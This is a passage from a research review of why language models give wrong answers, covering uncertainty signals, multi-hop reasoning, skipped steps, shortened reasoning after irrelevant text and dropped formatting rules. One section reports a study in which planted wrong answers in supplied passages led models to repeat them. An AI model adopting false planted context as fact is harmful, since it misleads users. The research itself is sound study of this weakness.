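A model's uncertainty does reach its output if "output" includes probabilities, so Ruscio and Thompson's claim that it doesn't is too strong in that sense. In tests by Cheang and colleagues, the probability of the answer alone detected unassociated errors with a score of 0.86. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the signals available from a model's output. Adding the model's internal numbers raised AUROC by only 0.004 for free answers and 0.039 for multiple choice, so most of the useful information was already in the output.

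Ruscio and Thompson found that average confidence in Llama 3.1 8B was about half as high on the obscure and misleading questions as on the easy ones (0.024 against 0.047), while in Qwen 2.5 7B it hardly changed (0.244 against 0.251). They also found that a small push along the uncertainty direction changed the output about as much as a push in a random direction. The uncertainty direction therefore has no special effect on the output, but there is no evidence that its effect is unusually weak.

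*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tracked a classical Chinese language model that was not given later training to follow instructions or admit ignorance. Its internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger throughout training, but it never expressed doubt in words. That fits the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which apologised for not knowing Batkin only when it was in a chat.

There is also little sign that uncertainty changes how a model arrives at its answer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) tracked the probability of the final answer across the layers of five models. This probability rose abruptly at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong, although the paper found some evidence that more capable models behave differently.

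Researchers also disagree about why training leaves the signal unused. Ruscio and Thompson argue that pretraining always pushes a model towards certainty, because each example has a single correct next token. Kalai and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that the same training produces calibrated probabilities. If the same words precede "March" in half of the examples and "June" in the other half, a model predicts best by giving each a probability of 50%. It can still fabricate, because it has to write one of the two months instead of "I don't know".

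### What a misleading passage adds

The refusal mechanism depends on signs that an answer is missing, and a misleading passage supplies an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) measured the effect of such passages on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages. In the "missing" version, all five were on related topics but didn't contain the answer. In the "misleading" version, Setiawan took a passage that contained the right answer and replaced that answer with a wrong one of the same type. For instance, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn was changed to name Anne Archer.

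Setiawan tried five ways of getting the models to abstain and tested each on 532 questions with a misleading passage. The last column gives the cost when the passages were good, as the share of otherwise correct answers that the model withheld:

| Method | Answered despite a misleading passage | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| "Abstain if the context is insufficient" | 41.6% | 0% (the baseline) |
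| The same, with reasoning first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Check the passages against an answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The models could notice when an answer was missing, but not when it was false. With the plain instruction to abstain, they answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. On one of the two question sets, Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 74.3% when a passage was misleading.

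Across all five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers to questions with a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted name or number, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct. Without any passages, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so the 4.3% figure may overstate how easily a misleading passage overrides what they remember.

The prompts also told the models to answer only from the passages, so repeating the planted name follows the instructions and is not fabricated recall. Some of the other wrong answers may be fabricated, but they could also come from the remaining four passages.

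Checking a passage against a model's memory helps only if the memory is reliable. One model declined to answer from memory on 95% of the questions in one set, so there was almost nothing to compare the passages with. When the memory and the passage contain the same error, the check confirms the error.

A model's confidence is also an unreliable sign that its answer is correct. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found that misleading context often makes models confidently wrong. In several open models, a probe trained on internal signals detected unreliable answers better than confidence did, so some internal sign of the problem remains despite the misleading context.

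### How often current models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions. The score ranges from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In effect, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50%.

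In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a main score of 46. The difference implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and abstained or was only partly right on about 10%. So when it didn't have the correct answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54. Its accuracy was at most 66%, the third-highest result, so it got at most about 12% of the questions wrong. The most accurate model was not the one that guessed least. Scores have risen considerably since the benchmark's launch in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

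These figures count every wrong answer, so they are upper limits on fabricated recall. Some of the wrong answers will come from wrong retrieval instead, especially in the strongest models, which store nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested.

Developers' own figures can be much lower and depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. On launch day, OpenAI first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. These changes lowered Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance, and it later changed the rate again.

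## Why do models leave out steps?

A model can have every fact a question needs and still get the answer wrong because it leaves out a step, such as subtracting the two years the bakery was closed. This can happen even when the prompt contains no distracting text. The causes depend on whether the model answers at once or writes out its reasoning first.

### Finding the bridge fact in time

The forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* includes the test question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that has to answer immediately must find 86, the bridge fact, and use it to find radon in one pass through its layers. Researchers call this *latent* or *implicit* reasoning, and each step from one fact to the next a *hop*.

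*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how models do this. Several groups have found that early layers work out the bridge fact and later layers use it to find the answer. A layer can only use what earlier layers have produced, so if the model works out 86 too late, the layers that could have looked up the element have already run.

In one experiment from the survey, researchers copied the numbers from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the model from there. This *back-patching* gave the model a second chance to use the bridge fact and corrected some of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model had both facts but not enough layers left to combine them.

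Other failures happen even when the model recalls the bridge fact early enough. The bridge fact can be so strong in the upper layers that it outweighs the final answer, as if the model answered "86" instead of "radon". Llama-2 models often recalled the bridge fact reliably but did not apply it to the second hop.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation for this last problem. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions, but its accuracy stayed near chance when that fact had only appeared on its own.

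The model had found the bridge fact by layer 5 in both cases. The difference came from what the upper layers had learned. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers can find the answer alone, so the upper layers only learn to turn that answer into a word. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up a second fact, which they were not trained to do. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the single facts, presented in the model's internal form. Performance on the failed questions improved substantially, although this training included no two-hop examples.

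A related cause may be that a model represents the same thing differently when it is an answer and when it is the subject of a question. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that models trained on invented facts could combine them once the training data also mapped each bridge item, which is the answer in one fact and the subject of the next, to itself. Ordinary text may provide some similar training, because models learn from it to copy and restate names.

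Larger models have the same difficulty with newly learned facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that further trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out any steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. A model may therefore be able to recite a fact but not use it as a hop.

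### How much training latent reasoning needs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many examples a model needs. They trained small GPT-2-style models on 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data contained all the facts and a sample of questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Yao and colleagues increased the number of questions until the models could answer over 80% of unseen ones:

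| Hops | Possible questions | Too few training questions (accuracy) | Enough training questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | – | 20,000 (99.9%) |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 (4.9%) | 200,000 (94.6%) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 (6.3%) | 2,000,000 (100%) |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many training questions, but it also multiplied the number of possible questions by twenty, so the models needed a smaller share of them. The models could answer millions of questions they had never seen, so they had learned a general method.

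Models need so many training questions mostly because relations can be combined in many ways. When Yao and colleagues made every four-hop question start with the same two relations, 20,000 training questions were enough again. Teaching the models easier questions first also reduced the number needed, but it still rose with each added hop.

Extra hops also need extra layers. In the four-hop model, the bridge facts appeared in successively deeper layers, and Yao and colleagues argue theoretically that this growth in depth may be unavoidable. Training cannot add layers to a finished model, so the model can make only a limited number of hops before it writes anything.

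Ordinary text often contains too few combined facts for latent reasoning to develop, according to Pan and colleagues. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a question of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three said who was born in the same year as whom, and the last asked for a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the transformers did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Missing knowledge can't explain this failure, because all the facts were in the prompt.

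The strongest models do better but still fail often. The forum post reports results on questions built from facts that models have already learned, answered without any written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

### Right answers that skip the bridge fact

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show that the model found the bridge fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and the bridge fact is her birth year, 1984. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" also appear together in many texts, so a model can go straight from her name to the country. It could also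 guess the United States because it is a common answer.

The same association would give the wrong answer for an American actor born in 1980, when Moscow hosted the Games. The model would skip the same step in both cases, but only the second would count as an error. To measure latent reasoning properly, Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training.

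Evidence from inside models supports the distinction. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which models formed an internal representation of the bridge fact when they reasoned through both hops, but not on questions they could answer with a shortcut. When the researchers removed the shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. Many earlier successes at latent reasoning therefore probably came from associations between the first and last items.

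Some models also take shortcuts in arithmetic. They treat operations as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, which gives the right result for 3 + 5 but not for 3 − 5. Their accuracy collapsed when researchers shuffled the statements in the problem.

### Training solutions with missing steps

When a model writes its reasoning down, it doesn't have to complete every step in a single pass through its layers. Once it has written "Tesla died at 86", the number is part of the context, and the model can start the next step from its first layer. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that carry results forward from steps the model has already written. But a model can also leave out steps when it writes its reasoning down, and it may learn to do so from its training data.

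People who write solutions often skip what they find obvious. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls these omissions *thought leaps*. A solution to the bakery question makes one if it goes from "the tower was completed in 1889" straight to "so the bakery traded for 59 years" without showing the subtractions. Training on such solutions rewards a model for making the same leaps.

The researchers removed steps from a set of mathematical solutions and trained models on what was left. The most severe cuts reduced accuracy by up to 27.83% compared with training on the complete solutions. They then trained another model to find and fill gaps in existing solutions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9% on six mathematics tests after training on the original solutions in NuminaMath, a large collection, and 49.7% after training on the filled-in versions.

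The researchers also inserted generated steps at random places to check whether the extra text helped simply because it came from a model specialised in mathematics. For a small Qwen model trained on NuminaMath, this raised the average by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 points when the steps filled detected gaps, so filling the real gaps matters. Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the trained models skipped fewer steps in their own solutions, though, since complete examples could also have taught them better mathematics.

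### Missed keys in a maze

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) uses mazes to test long chains of steps. Each prompt states in short sentences which rooms in a grid connect, which doors need a key and where the keys are. The model has to list every action Bob must take to reach Alice, including picking up keys and unlocking doors. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one route between any two rooms and little need to search.

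The researchers can change the length of the solution, the number of locked doors and the amount of distracting information separately. In the main test they used a 40-by-40 grid with two keys and no distracting facts. Each model had five attempts at each of 40 problems per solution length. The success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of actions L:

success rate = e^(−L/L₀)

L₀ is the length at which the success rate falls to about 37%. It ranged from 85.7 actions for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers later added GPT-5, whose success rate declined in the same way.

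Omitting steps was one of the main failures. As paths grew longer, most of the actions Llama-4 Maverick listed were still correct, but it listed a much smaller share of the necessary ones. Even Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes left out the detour to fetch a key, which made the rest of its plan impossible. In another case, it moved directly between two rooms that weren't connected, skipping several rooms and a locked door.

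An answer had to match the ideal solution exactly to count as a success, so models failed for harmless detours as well as for omitted steps. The scores also don't show why a model left out a key. It may have overlooked the sentence about the locked door, or it may have read the sentence and lost track of it while planning.

Gemini's success rate fell from over 70% to about 20% when the task included as many distracting facts as useful ones. But the distracting facts could describe connections and keys that didn't exist, so the model may sometimes have planned a sensible route from false information.

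### Are the errors independent?

An exponential decline is what one would expect if a model had the same small chance of error at every step. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing N steps without an error is p^N. With p = 0.99:

- 10 steps: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%
- 100 steps: 0.99^100 ≈ 37%
- 500 steps: 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

Gemini's L₀ of 85.7 corresponds to a success rate of about 98.8% per action, so a model can get almost every step right and still fail most long problems.

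Under the independent-error model, the chance of an early error doesn't depend on the problem's length. With p = 0.99, the chance of an error in the first five steps is about 5%, whether the problem has 20 steps or 80. But Ramezanali and colleagues found that early errors were more common on longer problems. An error at step 5, for example, was much more likely in an 80-step solution than in a 20-step one.

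The contrast is even clearer among failed attempts, where Gemini's first errors came earlier as problems got longer. If errors were independent, the first one would come later in longer problems, because they have more late steps at which to fail. On average, it would come at about step 10 in failed 20-step problems and at about step 35 in failed 80-step problems.

The chance of success at each step must therefore depend on the problem as a whole. Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that models struggle to plan a long solution from the outset. Longer maze descriptions probably don't explain the result, because the grid was the same size for every solution length. But longer routes may also require harder decisions early on, such as which key to fetch first.

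The formula can still be a useful summary. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted it to five models on three kinds of task. On a task that required tracking seven variables, they estimated p at 0.987 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which predicts 52% accuracy after 50 steps. The observed accuracy was 55%. But a good fit to the overall success rate doesn't prove that errors are independent.

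Chapra and colleagues call the formula optimistic because an error in the context makes later errors more likely. But p^N already counts an attempt with a single error as a failure, so this reason isn't convincing. The seqBench result is a better reason for caution, because if p falls as problems get longer, an estimate from short problems will be too high for long ones.

### Following a complete list of instructions

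In a maze, the model has to work out which steps it needs. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* by giving models the whole procedure. Each prompt contained two numbers and a list of simple calculations, such as "add the first two values" or "divide the last result by the second value". The model only had to carry them out in order and report the final result. Across 15 models, average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

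Part of this drop came from models not finishing their work. The share of responses with a readable final answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. Many models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. The share of responses that did this rose by 54 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 20 for the much larger Kimi-K2.5. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer later in the same response.

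The count of missing steps is approximate. Panda and colleagues searched the responses for labels such as "Step 12", so a calculation that a model did but didn't label would count as missing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer very early without writing out the steps, and it may have done some of them internally.

Other difficulties contributed to the fall in accuracy. Repeated multiplication produced numbers with more than 190 digits, and accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Models also had trouble finding earlier results, and average accuracy fell by another 24 points when a calculation could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. In some of those errors, the model may have applied the right operation to the wrong earlier value rather than omitted a step.

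Here the independent-error model is wrong in the opposite direction and predicts too many failures. If the 63% success rate on five steps reflected a constant chance of error at each step, the rate on 95 steps would be 0.63^19, or less than 0.02%. The actual average was 20%, probably because it combines very different cases. Some models did badly at every length, and some operations were much harder than others. Models fail the hard cases even when the procedure is short, but can still complete long procedures in the easy cases.

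### When a missing step does no harm

When a step is missing from a model's written reasoning, the model may have failed to do a necessary step, done the step without writing it down, or reached an answer that didn't require it.

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, classified 1,080 answers from six models by hand. The questions required facts from several documents supplied in the prompt. The researchers counted a hop each time the model drew evidence from a new document, and compared the total with the number required. Two of their seven categories are for answers with too few hops, one where every hop made is correct and one where at least one is wrong.

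Models took too many hops more often than too few, especially on harder questions, where they followed irrelevant documents. Incomplete chains rarely led to a correct answer, but on questions that compared two things, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes left out a hop and still answered correctly. It is unclear from the trace whether the model used the missing document without mentioning it, already knew the fact or took a shortcut.

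Another way to test the importance of a written step is to delete it. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish. In one condition they removed some of the intermediate steps and ended the text with "Therefore, the answer is:". They used 100 problems and compared each model's accuracy with and without the deletion:

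| Model | Correct partial solution | With steps deleted | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 78% | 63% | −15 |
| Ministral 8B | 96% | 86% | −10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 89% | −3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 95.2% | 93.0% | −2.2 |

Nine of the 13 models lost no accuracy, including the small Gemma 3 4B. A wrong calculation in the partial solution had a much larger effect, reducing average accuracy by 18 points.

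The responses show why the effect of deleted steps varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the missing step and worked through it before answering. In one example, Ministral 3B guessed a number. The problems needed only about 3 to 10 steps, so the models that worked out the missing steps here might not be able to rebuild a much longer chain.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model did every step properly. In the experiments by Chapra and colleagues, 14.5% of correct answers followed a trace with a wrong step. A better check is to change the information a step uses. If the bakery's closure lasts five years instead of two, the correct answer changes from 59 to 56. A model whose answer changes in the same way has probably taken the closure into account, even if its trace never mentions it.

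## How does surrounding text cut reasoning and checking short?

Text unrelated to a problem can also make a model leave out steps. Reasoning models tend to write shorter traces when the prompt contains such text, mostly because they do less checking after they find an answer. A missing check is an omitted step only if the answer needed it, so a shorter trace is not always worse.

### The same problems in four contexts

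In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems in four contexts: alone, together with a second independent problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays labelled "old data", and as the second turn of a chat that began with a different problem. The table shows accuracy on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The brackets give the average trace length in tokens for the problem alone, and the change from that length in the other contexts. For paired problems, the length given is half that of the combined trace.

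| Model | Alone | With a second problem | After Shakespeare | Second turn of a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 62.4% (−30%) | 67.8% (−43%) | 67.0% (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 52.8% (−39%) | 67.0% (−32%) | 71.0% (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (−28%) | 64.0% (−51%) | 69.3% (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% (23,090) | 67.0% (−41%) | 80.3% (−14%) | 82.5% (−6%) |
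| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 65.0% (−34%) | 70.8% (−21%) | 72.8% (+3%) |

Reasoning traces became shorter in every case except Kimi's second turn, where they grew by 3%. Accuracy always fell, although with 400 problems a difference of two or three points could be chance. The largest losses mostly came from pairing problems, but the model has to solve the second problem too, so Shakespeare and the earlier chat are better tests of irrelevant text.

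The amount by which a model shortens its reasoning is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses. The largest reduction was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Gemini 3 Flash's average reasoning trace fell by 74%, from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, when the question came in the second turn of a chat. Its accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 88.7%. When the question followed Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b shortened its reasoning by 66%, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

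A problem's difficulty seems to matter more. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each on two models, both alone and after text from Shakespeare. Most of the drop in scores came from problems that the models already found medium or hard. Chance alone would tend to raise the scores on those problems, since problems selected for low scores usually score higher on a second attempt.

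Even a small amount of surrounding text can shorten reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, adding a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces by 18%, and longer additions shortened them by about half. Adding Shakespeare text shortened the traces by 53%, but it shortened the model's responses by only 19% when the model answered without a separate reasoning trace.

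The topic of the added text made little difference. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, the two models they tested wrote even slightly shorter traces, and their accuracy stayed about the same. The effect also appeared in programming, where Qwen3.5-27B's average trace fell from 22,837 tokens to 6,222 in the second turn of a chat, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%.

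### Where the cut falls

To find out what the models left out, Rodionov and colleagues located the first candidate answer in each trace on MATH-500. The text before that answer is mostly the search for a solution, and the text after it includes the checking.

| Model | Tokens before the first candidate answer, alone → after Shakespeare | Tokens after it, alone → after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 → 698 (−12%) | 2,624 → 1,677 (−36%) |
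| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 → 516 (−10%) | 4,115 → 2,029 (−51%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 → 638 (−3%) | 1,273 → 589 (−54%) |

With surrounding text, the models took almost as long to reach a first answer but stopped sooner afterward. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the reduction in tokens came after the first candidate answer. The researchers also classified this model's sentences by function and found that it ended the trace immediately after stating a final answer 57% of the time when given the problem alone and 68% of the time when the problem followed Shakespeare text.

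The traces showed no sign that the plays had confused the model. It usually ignored them or dismissed them in a sentence. In one trace it briefly considered whether the problem came from *Coriolanus*, rejected the idea and returned to the mathematics.

### Does the context itself end the reasoning?

The added Shakespeare text could shorten a reasoning trace in two ways. It might make the model more likely to stop at any given point, or it might lead the model to write a different solution that seems to need less checking.

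Rodionov and colleagues separated these possibilities with a resampling test. They took traces that Qwen3-32B had written with irrelevant text in the prompt, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. They varied the amount of Shakespeare in the prompt and left the rest of the trace unchanged. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000. Words that often introduce a check or a doubt became rarer. Between no added text and 16,000 tokens, the share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "but" fell from 46% to 20%.

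Every continuation started from the same unfinished traces, so it must have been the added text that made the model more likely to stop.

The result is less clear in other models. Qwen3.5-27B, given traces it had written after Shakespeare's plays, stopped in 3.1% of cases when the researchers removed the plays and 11.0% when they kept them. Gemma 4 31B stopped in 16.1% of cases either way, although an earlier chat turn raised this to 32.9%. The plays must therefore have shortened Gemma's traces in some other way, perhaps by changing what it wrote earlier.

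A similar test measured confidence. The researchers again removed the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's traces, then inserted a request to rate the partial solution on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The table shows how often the model chose the top rating:

| Where the trace came from | Rated with no added text | Rated after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 90.4% |
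| Problem after Shakespeare | 41.2% | 85.4% |

When the plays weren't in the prompt, the model was less confident in traces it had written after Shakespeare than in traces it had written without the plays, which is reasonable if the former contained less checking. Adding the plays to the prompt made it more confident in both kinds of trace and removed most of the difference between them. This higher confidence could explain why the model stops early, but the size of the increase depends on the rating scale. On the original scale, the model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings. When it gave a number from 0 to 99 instead, the share of top scores for traces written without the plays rose only from 82.1% to 90.2%. The experiment also didn't test whether the higher ratings were less accurate.

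### Does less checking cause the wrong answers?

If the missing checks cause the errors, restoring them should improve accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." to reasoning traces that models had written for olympiad problems preceded by Shakespeare's plays. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, still far below the 74.5% it scored on the problems alone.

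A late check recovered most of Gemma's loss but little of Qwen's, and it worked better after the plays were removed. Irrelevant text apparently makes checks less effective as well as less frequent. Another experiment suggests that short traces are only part of the problem. After extra training on prompts with irrelevant text, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model kept its traces close to their normal length, but its accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from 96.1% to 89.8% when the problems followed 32,000 tokens of unrelated chat.

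### Possible explanations

Rodionov and colleagues did not trace the effect inside the models, so any explanation is conjecture. They suggest that models estimate their own confidence poorly in contexts unlike those in their training. The Olmo results fit this idea. From the first stage of reasoning training onwards, the reasoning versions wrote shorter traces after Shakespeare text, while the ordinary chat version wrote longer answers with the same text.

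Irrelevant text could also change how hard the problem appears to the model. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the length of a reasoning trace from a model's activations before it wrote the first word, with a correlation of 0.84 in one case. Subtracting the average difference between the activations for hard and easy problems raised the logit of the marker that ends the reasoning and made traces shorter. If irrelevant text such as Shakespeare shifts the activations in the same direction, the model would stop early, but the experiments did not include irrelevant text.

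Changing the first word of a trace can also greatly shorten the reasoning that follows. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced only the first word of a 200-token opening and let the model continue. Changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut the remaining reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 1,461 tokens to 419. Irrelevant text might shorten reasoning by making openings like this more likely, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the context still had an effect in the resampling test, which kept the opening fixed.

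In a chat, the model may imitate its own earlier brevity. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, rewrote models' earlier reasoning as terse notes partway through a task. Their later reasoning was shorter in 151 of 172 comparisons, and the median reduction was 20% to 50%, depending on the model. Paraphrases of about the original length had almost no effect on average. In a coding test, 61% of DeepSeek's successful runs with its original notes included at least 350 tokens of reasoning before it submitted a finished program. None of its successful runs with terse notes did. Terse notes also shorten the context, so a longer context can't be the only thing that shortens reasoning. However, imitation doesn't explain the effect of Shakespeare's plays, because they contain no earlier reasoning to copy.

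Some distractors lengthen reasoning traces instead. Lee and colleagues grouped distractors by how closely they resembled the question, and found that traces grew longer and accuracy fell as the resemblance increased. Longer distractors did not produce longer output, so the researchers think that models use the extra tokens on passages they mistake for useful evidence. The olympiad lemmas were about mathematics but weren't written to resemble a particular problem, which may be why they shortened traces as the Shakespeare text did.

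Lee and colleagues also found that adding up to ten hard distractors made models' token probabilities more spread out, a sign of uncertainty. Adding passages of Shakespeare, however, made Qwen3-32B state higher confidence. Token probabilities and stated confidence aren't equivalent measures, but together the results suggest that a model can fail by checking too little after text it recognises as irrelevant, or by reasoning at length about irrelevant text it doesn't recognise as such.

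### Instructions dropped during a second task

Models also drop explicit instructions when they have something else to do. Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to carry out an intention later, such as posting a letter on the way home. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested something similar with 90 prompts that combined a task and a formatting rule, such as writing an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal then added a second task to the prompt and used a program to check whether the response still followed the rule:

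| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

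Every added task lowered compliance, but harder tasks didn't always lower it more. DeepSeek followed the rule more often with three arithmetic problems than with one. The figures for five problems come from few prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for o4-mini runs from 54% to 80%.

Mittal examined 187 responses that solved the added task but broke a rule the model had followed when that task was absent. In 169 of them, spanning four of the five categories, the model followed the rule in one part of the response but not throughout, so "forgetting" may be the wrong word for many of these failures. DeepSeek, for instance, avoided commas while rewriting a sentence and then used them in an arithmetic solution.

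Sometimes the model's reading of the rule was reasonable. One prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song correctly and then wrote the summary, which the checking program marked as a failure. The model applied the rule only to the song, while the program applied it to the whole response, so a failure of this kind may not mean that the model forgot the rule.

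Compliance rose to 90–100% when Mittal put the rule under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end. But these prompts also left out the original writing task, leaving the model with only one task, so the reminder may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### Rules to do something and rules to refrain

Rules about the end of a response were among the most fragile in Mittal's tests, while models nearly always obeyed rules to avoid commas or certain words. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) seems to find the reverse in long sessions. Models investigated a website fault under eight formatting rules, which they read in the second turn. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The models then wrote a long report at some point between turns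 5 and 25.

Mistral Large 3 included the required incident number in every report, but the share of its reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25. Gamage concludes that models keep following requirements but obey prohibitions less often as a conversation goes on.

The results for individual rules give a different picture. Gamage has them for four models, one of which, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. In the other three, the decline among prohibitions came mostly from the rule against bullet points, with a further decline in Mistral for the rule against code blocks. Comparing similar rules across the two studies removes much of the conflict:

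| Kind of rule | Change when Mittal added one arithmetic problem (o4-mini, DeepSeek, Llama) | Range of compliance from turn 5 to turn 25 in Gamage (Mistral, Nemotron, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| End with a set phrase | −17, −50, −17 points | 93–100%, 43–93%, 23–47% |
| Bullet points (a set number in Mittal, none in Gamage) | −12, −44, −11 points | 20–73%, 43–77%, 10–60% |
| Avoid a particular word | 0, 0, +6 points | 90–100%, 97–100%, 90–100% |

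In both studies, models follow bans on particular words well but are unreliable at following rules about bullet points and required endings. Mittal had only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the exact changes mean little. Still, the comparison suggests that whether a rule requires or forbids something matters less than how strongly it goes against the model's habits. Models often use bullet points in technical reports, but they can easily avoid the word "however".

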